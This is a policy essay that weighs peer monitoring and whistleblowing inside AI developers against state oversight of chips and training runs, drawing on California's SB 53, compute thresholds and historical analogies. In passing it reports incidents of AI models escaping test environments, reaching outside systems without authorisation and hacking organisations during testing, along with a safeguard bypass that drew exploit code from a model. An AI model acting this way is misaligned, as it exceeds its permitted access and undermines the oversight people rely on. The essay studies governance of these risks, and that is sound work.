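# Peer monitoring among AI developers as an alternative to state oversight of compute

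## What is being compared

Peer monitoring and state oversight of compute are two ways of finding and stopping dangerous work on artificial intelligence (AI). Under state oversight, a government tracks the specialised chips and data centres that supply AI developers with computing power, or compute, and acts on what it finds. Under peer monitoring, engineers watch what their colleagues are building, object when it breaks a rule, and report it if objecting fails. The dispute is over whether peer monitoring could replace state oversight or only add to it.

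Suppose a large AI company has published a safety rule that work on a model in training must stop once the model passes a set score on a test of skill at designing pathogens, and can't resume until a review panel has met. An engineer there sees in a shared log of experiments that a colleague's project passed that score two weeks ago and is still running, with no review on file.

A monitoring system has to do four jobs: detect the breach, which the engineer has just done; judge whether it really is a breach and how serious it is; report it to a person with power over the project; and stop the project and keep it stopped. If the system fails at any one of these, the project keeps running.

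### Detecting, judging, reporting and stopping

In two recent cases, software found the problem, although colleagues are often closest to the evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes training at OpenAI in which the programs that score a model's work could also read its written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may stop reasoning openly. OpenAI learned of the mistake when it built a system to scan its past training runs. In the other case, Anthropic's models had reached the open internet without authorisation during four cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company discovered one incident from January only in August. No group of colleagues can read 481 million transcripts,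 so software must do some of the detection, whoever is in charge of it.

Judging is harder than the engineer's case suggests, because the colleague may hold an exemption or the test may have given a false reading. The legal standard is also high. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a skipped review comes close to that standard. Judging is harder still for an outsider. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the state office receiving a report must understand the technical claim, test whether it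 is true and decide how to respond. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

The engineer can take the concern to the colleague, a manager, an internal hotline, the attorney general or a journalist. SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The law's special protections cover only staff whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not cover the engineer. But Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that California also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute, and that a large developer breaches SB 53 if it violates its own published safety policy. The engineer's position would be weaker if the company had kept its pathogen rule private.

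A report does not stop work by itself, though the colleague might back down when challenged or a manager might cancel the project. Companies do sometimes halt their own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a temporary halt to some training and testing. The state's power to stop work can also be limited. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, and gives no official the power to halt a training run. Nuclear arms control deliberately separates checking from enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance, then refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council.

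### Compute, training runs and frontier developers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require human skill. A model learns during a training run, in which software passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. No other stage of development takes as much compute. Engineers measure the size of a run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

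A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, lawmakers have set thresholds for the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later adjustments to the same model. The European Union's safety requirements start lower, at 10^25, as Kodama and Chen set out. Governments can hope to detect work near the frontier because it uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and by early 2025 it was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues.

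### What counts as dangerous AI work

Three sorts of activity fall under the phrase, and they leave very different traces. The most obvious is training a model with hazardous capabilities. SB 53 lists giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, and escaping the control of a developer or user. The engineer's colleague is doing this sort of work, and if the model is large, the run will appear in a data centre's records.

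Research that reduces the compute such models need is also dangerous, since it lets a smaller training run reach the same ability. The research itself may use so little compute that it is hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP, which is one hundred-thousandth of the Californian threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Promising ideas tend to need larger tests later, which are easier to spot. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that work on alternative kinds of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers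 and ordinary hardware.

The remaining kind is unsafe internal use, where a company runs a powerful model on its own premises in a way that could hurt people outside. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted in July 2026 that a model had hacked into the systems of three organisations during testing. The hacking did not depend on the model's release. Tracking chips helps less here because the chips are usually in a known data centre doing what looks like ordinary work. Baker and colleagues say it is a large step from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it.

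### Who counts as a peer

The term peer monitoring comes from management research. *Performance Implications of Peer Monitoring* (Loughry and Tosi, 2008) uses it to mean individuals noticing and responding to their peers' behaviour or results. The paper distinguishes direct monitoring, such as correcting a coworker's mistake, from indirect monitoring, such as gossiping about the coworker or avoiding them. An engineer who asks a colleague about a missing review is monitoring directly, while one who only complains about the colleague over lunch is monitoring indirectly.

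Gomez-Conde, Lopez-Valeiras and colleagues, in *Quality of performance metrics, informal peer monitoring, and goal commitment*, use a narrower definition, in which peer monitoring works by social pressure among equals, without formal enforcement or formal reports to supervisors. On that definition, the engineer is no longer doing peer monitoring once they email a manager. Proposals for AI need the wider definition, which includes whistleblowing, where an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it.

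Peers may be colleagues inside one company, researchers across a profession, or whole companies that watch each other. Loughry (2010), in *Peer Control in Organizations*, covers the first two groups, since she counts workers at the same level or in the same field as peers. Colleagues see the most of each other's work. Members of a profession see less, but they can act together where one employee would be exposed. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited it with the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development, so this was peer pressure in favour of state involvement. Companies see the least of each other's work, because they can test a rival's released models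 but not those it keeps in-house, though they have the money and technical staff to support a complaint.

Peer monitors are easy to confuse with other people in and around a company who watch for breaches. A compliance department checks other people's work on management's instructions and with its authority. An engineer acting as a peer monitor has neither that duty nor that authority, but may have a clearer view of the project. Outside auditors have agreed access for a limited period. Kodama and Chen report that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get at least twenty business days with a model before release. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists in-house auditors, third-party evaluations, espionage and whistleblowers as separate measures, and they fail in different ways. An executive can overrule a compliance officer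 or limit what an auditor sees, but cannot easily remove what an engineer already knows from the project's logs.

State informers are an awkward comparison for peer monitoring because they too are ordinary people reporting on those around them. In North Korea, for example, a large network of informants reports suspected crimes and disloyalty to the authorities. An informer serves an authority that sets the rules, often recruits the informer and alone decides what happens next. A peer in an AI company, by contrast, acts on a rule the group knows about and can start by speaking to the person concerned. Paying people for reports blurs this distinction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Scher suggests the same model for reports of secret AI projects.

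### Substitute or complement

Peer monitoring is a substitute for state oversight if developers do all four jobs themselves, and a complement if they do some of the jobs and an authority does the rest. The engineer's case has a different outcome under each arrangement.

| Job | Peers as a substitute | Peers as a complement | State oversight of compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The engineer sees the log | The engineer sees the log, or inspectors notice the run | Inspectors notice the run, if it is large enough |
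| Judge | Colleagues agree that the project breaks the rule | A regulator decides, using the engineer's evidence | A regulator decides from records and tests |
| Report | The engineer tells colleagues, managers or the wider profession | The engineer tells the regulator | The developer or data centre files a report |
| Stop | Colleagues refuse to help, or managers cancel the project | Managers cancel it, or the state forces them to | The state penalises the company or cuts off its compute |

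The case changes if the colleague is running the project on the chief executive's orders. If peer monitoring complements state oversight, the engineer can still go to the regulator. If it replaces state oversight, the managers who would have cancelled the project are the ones who want it, and stopping it depends on enough people refusing to work, or on pressure from the profession and rival companies. Much of the argument for keeping a state role rests on cases like this one, and showing that colleagues are better at detection does not answer it.

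Management research offers indirect evidence. Loughry and Tosi studied 67 work units in a theme park and found that units with more direct peer monitoring had fewer behaviour problems. The link was stronger where supervisors monitored less, which suggests that peer monitoring was substituting for supervision. But this does not show that units with peer monitoring alone do as well as units with both. Gomez-Conde and colleagues' survey of store managers at the Brazilian arm of a large retailer suggests instead that good formal control and good peer control go together. Managers who rated the company's formal performance measures as clear and fair also reported more open correction and praise among themselves and less gossip. Neither workplace had much in common with an AI company, where a breach may be rare, hard to recognise and profitable for the employer.

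### The three positions

Supporters of state oversight think governments should track AI chips, data centres and large training runs, and have the power to act on what they find. They argue that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for governing compute, but concede that dangerous uses of small amounts of it will need other approaches.

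Supporters of peer monitoring argue that the people doing the work notice danger sooner and understand it better than any regulator could, so their objections and reports can replace state oversight. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) rates employees as "significantly better able to detect risks than hypothetical regulators" and reports that in other industries whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light, against 16.5% for internal audits. These figures concern detection, so they don't show that employees can replace a regulator. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former staff of AI companies were more cautious in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They called employees "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account, but only as long as effective government oversight was missing, and they also asked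 for a channel to regulators.

Those who want both hold that each method catches violations the other misses. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on large-scale AI. Three use chips or devices attached to them. The other three, which they call personnel-based verification, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. The Institute for Law & AI likewise expects whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however strong the government's other powers become.

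The positions part on these points:

- How much dangerous work can colleagues see, particularly when a company divides a project so that each person knows only a piece of it, or gives the research to AI systems?
- Will people who see a breach do anything about it? Criminologists would ask whether the group has collective efficacy, meaning mutual trust joined to a shared expectation that members will step in.
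- Can a report reach someone who is competent to judge it and does not answer to the people it accuses?
- Who can stop a project that a company's own leaders want?
- Can rival developers hold each other to a rule while they compete for the same customers?
- How badly could a government misuse its view of the world's chips, and how badly could a company or a state misuse a workforce that has learned to report on itself?

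## The case for state oversight of compute

Supporters of state oversight worry most about a company whose leaders want to pursue a dangerous project. They can accept that colleagues will restrain most developers most of the time and still want oversight for the exceptions. They also argue that chips are easier for a government to find, count and cut off than anything else an AI project needs.

### When one defector is enough

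The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself, and he hypothesises that the urn holds at least one. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, and mentions AI only as one of several fields that might produce such a technology.

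The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to show restraint. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance each year of breaking a rule against some catastrophic experiment. The chance that at least one breaks it in a given year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With twenty equally careful developers, it is about 64%.

Improving people's motives also helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a disaster would take. For example, a million people might be willing, and the number needed might be equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and a million. Halving the million would then avert disaster only if the number needed were between half a million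 and a million, which has a probability of about 5%.

Frontier AI is closer to another of his cases, in which a few powerful actors have ordinary reasons to take a terrible risk. He imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear test had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ruling this out would take ten years. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. In such a case, one actor's caution may not help much, because its rivals would carry on.

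This argument depends on a single breach being catastrophic. When a developer skips a safety review, several other things would usually have to go wrong before a disaster occurred. Nor is the argument enough by itself to justify tracking chips. Bostrom notes that restricting materials fails once they are widely available, and his general remedy requires both very effective policing within states and an authority able to bind states to one another. He doesn't say whether such powers would be worth their dangers. His more modest suggestions, for biotechnology, include tracking key materials, stricter customer checks by suppliers and better whistleblower systems.

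### Why chips are a good thing to watch

Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for monitoring chips in particular. They judged that a government can detect compute, measure it, deny it to someone and trace it through a supply chain more easily than it can data, algorithms or skilled people.

Large clusters of chips are hard to overlook. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and need permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only around 140 data centres of about 100 megawatts or more in 2023.

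Chips are also easy to withhold. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect that customer. Nobody can recall a published algorithm this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Measuring compute takes little more than counting and multiplication. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and needs about 145 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator who knows the number and type of chips a company has can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of any model it could have trained by a given date.

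Very few firms can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to know where the chips go can start with a handful of companies, although market shares can change.

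Sastry and colleagues rate skilled people as a worse target for oversight than compute, moderately easy to detect but hard to quantify. They also say that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a state may govern people. This part of the case is underrated. An inspector who counts machines has less need to know what engineers say to each other, whereas peer monitoring means watching the engineers themselves.

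Sastry and colleagues think that rules should cover the development of models as well as their use, for several reasons. A finished model is a file, and someone can run a copy on a small number of chips, so a regulator who waits for release may be unable to find all the copies. Thieves may take the file even if the developer never publishes it. Some models could do harm out of proportion to how widely they are used, and a model running inside its developer's own network may have access to private code, including its own weights.

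### From the factory to the training run

Full oversight would mean tracking each chip through its working life. The maker would give the chip an identifier that is hard to remove or copy, then record the sale in a registry. Every later seller would also record their sale, and auditors would compare the entries with the chips they found in data centres. Governments have long experience of tracking goods and payments, but the international chip registry is still a proposal. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called it an open question how to add a cheap identifier without damaging the chip.

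The next step is to find out where the chips are running. Satellite images already reveal most large data centres, but many of those buildings contain ordinary computers. Owners can supply the missing information by declaring the location and total computing power of each cluster.

Developers rent many of their chips, so the owner of a data centre is often not the company training the model. Cloud providers would have to verify who their large customers are and report unusually large jobs. They already have much of this information, because they commonly bill by the chip-hour. Banks similarly check customers' identities and report large cash payments.

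Regulators can use a training compute threshold to identify which runs deserve attention. The developer adds up the operations it expects to use. If the total exceeds the threshold, it must notify the authorities, assess the dangers or submit the model for testing, depending on the law. The EU and California already use such thresholds.

Checking that the declared total is true is much harder. A chip receives a stream of very simple instructions, from which an inspector can't easily tell what the whole program is for, and the data may be private or commercially valuable. Researchers have proposed several ways round this:

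- With on-chip logging, the chip would keep a cryptographically protected record of its work, which the developer could later show to an inspector.
- In a technique called proof-of-learning, the developer would save evidence from the training process that shows how much computation it took.
- Network taps would measure the traffic between machines. A cluster serving customers exchanges data with the internet constantly, while one that is training a model mostly reads data stored nearby.
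- Power sensors would record how much electricity the chips draw, so that an inspector could compare the pattern with the declared work.

Cloud billing records, network equipment and power meters already exist, but researchers are still developing a system that combines such signals into evidence a suspicious government would accept, without exposing the developer's secrets. Proposals for enforcement through hardware are at a similar stage. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can connect to only a limited number of other chips, and chips that carry out a large training run only when several parties approve it.

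In the case of the engineer who found a colleague's project still running after it had passed the limit on a pathogen test, inspectors with every tool listed above would know where the run was, how large it had become and that it hadn't stopped. They would not know the test score, or that nobody had held the review, unless the company told them or they examined the model themselves.

### What governments watch in December 2026

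Very little of this system is in operation. The European and Californian laws both use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. The EU's threshold applies only to models deployed in the EU, and the European AI Office can grant a waiver, as Kodama and Chen explain. EU enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. California's SB 53 has a stricter tier for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

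A covered company's duties concern its models and conduct. Large developers in California must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Under these laws, officials learn what happens inside a company largely from the company's own reports.

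An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 brought the United States closer to monitoring compute directly. It required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large computing clusters and share the results of safety tests. It also covered large computing jobs that foreign customers ran on American cloud services. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

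His own order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead tells agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The definition does not depend on chips or the amount of compute used in training, and the order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

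The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

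The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

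OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that every developer asked to cooperate now faces the threat of export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as licensing in practice. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (2026) noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

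| Measure | What it watches | Use of compute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety requirements | Developers and their models | 10^25 operations decides who is covered | Law; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and their models | 10^26 operations decides who is covered | Law |
| US order of October 2023 | Training runs, clusters, foreign cloud customers and test results | Watched directly | Rescinded in January 2025 |
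| US order of June 2026 | Models' cyber abilities before release | None | Voluntary; framework unpublished |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to two released models | None | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |

The Anthropic episode supports the case for state oversight only in part. A government got two leading models withdrawn within three days of their release, which peer developers have no authority to do. But the information came from researchers at another company, and chip tracking would not have produced it. The controls also came after release, when a government has fewer options. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* attributes the reversal to the difficulty of restricting one model while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The problem is worse for models whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the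 Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers have lost control of such models and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. This gives some support to the case for governments acting earlier, while a model still depends on a large cluster.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that they become outdated. According to figures in Sastry and colleagues, the computing performance a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so the cost of a training run of fixed size falls by three-quarters in four to five years. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more companies whose models are far from the frontier, and miss dangerous models that need less compute than their predecessors did.

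Regulators could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the classified benchmark in the June order a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order provided. This is fair, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a poor one for specialised models. Supporters of compute oversight reply that a regulator has to know a model exists before testing it. They would use compute as a first filter, revise the threshold regularly and use tests to decide what happens to models above it. That seems right, though it leaves much of the work to examiners with access to the company.

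Others object that small or hidden clusters will escape oversight. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They also acknowledge that someone determined could conceal a data centre, and that monitoring large sites would reveal less if developers could spread training across many smaller ones. But they reply that concealment would probably add a good deal to the cost, and that the most capable general-purpose models have so far needed the most compute. Because falling costs will weaken this reply, they suggest using the time before dangerous abilities become cheap to build defences, such as better cybersecurity.

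Even perfect domestic records would not cover computing abroad. American officials have no right to inspect data centres in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI develop advanced models. Supporters of state oversight answer that the few countries that control the supply chain have influence well beyond their borders, and that an international registry could give them more information about compute elsewhere. But the restrictions that provide this influence also give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Supporters also hope that openness would calm rivalries. During the Cold War, overestimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure for an American build-up, and governments unsure what a rival's data centres are doing could make the same mistake. However, Sastry and colleagues concede that more transparency could speed up a race in certain cases.

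Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, raised a more basic doubt. They argued that nuclear weapons were physical objects inspectors could count, whereas the main advances in AI take place in people's minds and in laboratories. This doubt seems overstated for the largest models, because training one still takes many thousands of chips. It has more force for research, since some of the work that makes later models cheaper uses too few chips to show up in a registry.

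## The case for relying on colleagues

Colleagues usually know what a project is for, which nobody can work out from the number of operations it uses. Supporters of peer monitoring start from this advantage and add that much important AI research uses too little compute for a government to notice, that insiders are already in place where the law is missing or slow, and that people can watch one another without a central authority. Nearly all of these writers still want some role for an authority, so the case for replacing the state altogether has to be assembled from the parts that each of them defends.

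### Knowing what a project is for

Two training runs of 10^24 operations look the same to someone counting operations, even if one team wants a model that designs vaccines and the other wants one that designs pathogens. The engineers know what their model is for because they chose the training data and the tests.

Arms control scholars made the general argument in the late 1950s. Bansak (2012) describes their idea of "non-physical inspection", in which inspectors look for what people know about a violation rather than for buildings, materials or seismic tremors. AIWI comes closest to making the argument directly for AI, claiming that employees detect risks better than hypothetical regulators would.

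The small size of the field makes peer monitoring easier. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so there is a fair chance that someone who understands an unusual project will hear about it. Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions of a company regularly sign a statement that no banned research is going on there. But the statements would go to inspectors, so colleagues would assist an authority rather than replace it.

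### Research that needs few chips

The best evidence that important research can escape a chip registry comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The paper lists 36 techniques that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Barnett chose these models because their developers had published unusually full details about them.

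For each technique, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also worked out the speed of the hardware from the number and type of chips. Training the models in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A training run at California's threshold uses 2.5 million times as many operations.

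He then asked how many of the techniques researchers could still have developed under a strict limit. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A hardware limit of eight H100 chips gave a similar share, which is the one Scher cites. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

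The hardware result is the weaker of the two. Barnett's appendix omits hardware speeds for 13 of the 36 techniques, including eight of the ten that took the most operations, so the true share may well be below half. A technique can also take few operations to develop but require many chips. One method of splitting training across many machines took almost no computation to develop but used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, which a registry could detect.

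Barnett also counted only what researchers reported in their papers, which leaves out failed experiments and many of the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. Among techniques that took more than a negligible amount of computation, the number of operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. However, a strict cap would push researchers towards ideas that need less compute.

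This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on chip tracking alone, but it supports the case for peer monitoring less than it seems to. If three friends rent eight chips and work in private, they have no colleagues outside the project to object. Barnett concludes that limits on compute need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks, and doesn't propose leaving oversight to researchers.

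### Insiders where the state is absent

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed by 13 current and former AI company staff in June 2024, argued that AI companies have private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. At the time, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories did not expect every company to volunteer it, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also did not think special corporate governance structures would change that.

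That left the employees, but they faced two obstacles. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be at fault, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, when much of what worried them was legal. They therefore asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits;
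- to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The argument rested on the absence of effective government oversight. California and the EU have since passed laws that require developers to disclose more, so this premise is now weaker, though it still has some force. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that many of the most serious risks are still not illegal. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw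 this and warned a government body.

Colleagues can be useful years before a legislature acts, but that doesn't mean they should do the job permanently, and part of the letter counts against it. If a company's financial interests make its leaders unreliable, those interests also endanger employees who depend on the leaders for their pay and shares.

### Watching without a central authority

The most general defence of people watching each other comes from the writer David Brin, who argued in his 1997 book *The Transparent Society* that freedom is safest when citizens know enough to hold each other to account. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers a critical essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier with the example of a restaurant. Diners could eavesdrop on the next table, but they rarely do, because everyone would see them leaning over. If the owner put paper screens between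 the tables, an eavesdropper could listen at the screen unnoticed. Brin concludes that people's privacy is better protected when they can see each other than when screens separate them.

An AI company could work in a similar way if every engineer could read the log of experiments, including those run by senior managers. Engineers could then notice that a project had missed its review, without the need for an inspector. Many people would prefer this to letting a government permanently monitor the world's data centres.

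Schneier objects that information is more useful to people who already have power. A company that reads its engineers' messages can fire them, whereas engineers who read the company's plans may be able to do little. Brin replies that secrecy helps the powerful even more, and that free societies have coped with powerful groups by setting them against each other and letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations.

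Brin's argument is a good reply to Schneier, but a poor basis for doing without the state. Regulators are among the groups he wants to set against business. He is also encouraged by citizens who record the police, but he says that judges regularly throw out the resulting arrests, so these citizens rely on courts to protect them. He accepts that "we'll still need protectors". His argument also requires everyone to be able to see, whereas AI companies hide their research from one another and can restrict what their own staff see.

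### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Scientists have tried to restrain each other before, with mixed results. In January 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results privately instead of publishing them, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

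Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real. Fermi later agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. A laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists offered their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

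Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy in science, and the team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The team might also lose funding for its nuclear power work if others published first. A mistaken news release made them think the main results were already leaking out in America. Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now", and in April 1939 *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each split released three to four neutrons.

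Nobody could penalise Joliot, and his refusal ended the scheme. The Columbia group published its own papers. The French results prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

After war broke out in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in America kept publishing. In April 1940 Szilard raised the problem with the US government's uranium committee. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

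Szilard had some success with individuals. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed hiding the result, but kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but could never obtain enough of it.

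In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on producing neptunium, an essential step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who wrote it, had not seen the connection with fission. They knew why they had done the experiment but not how somebody else could use it, which is a problem for the claim that researchers know what their work is for.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, finally found an arrangement that worked. He used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of physicists. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within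 a few weeks his group controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

Germany's invasion of France, which came after Joliot's refusal, persuaded physicists such as Ernest Lawrence, who would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan also no longer depended on every author's consent, because a few editors decided what appeared in print. An American physicist could still object, but would have had few other places to publish.

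The episode shows that peers can set up an effective control themselves if they hold a chokepoint and agree that the danger is urgent. However, Breit's group restricted only the publication of papers, and Szilard was meanwhile urging the government to support the research. An AI company could comply with a similar restriction while secretly building something dangerous.

### Societal verification

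Disarmament campaigners wanted scientists to reveal dangerous work to outsiders. In 1958 Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia, proposed "inspection by the people". As Bansak explains, Melman reasoned that a major violation of a disarmament treaty would need many participants, and that a leak from any one of them would be enough to stop it.

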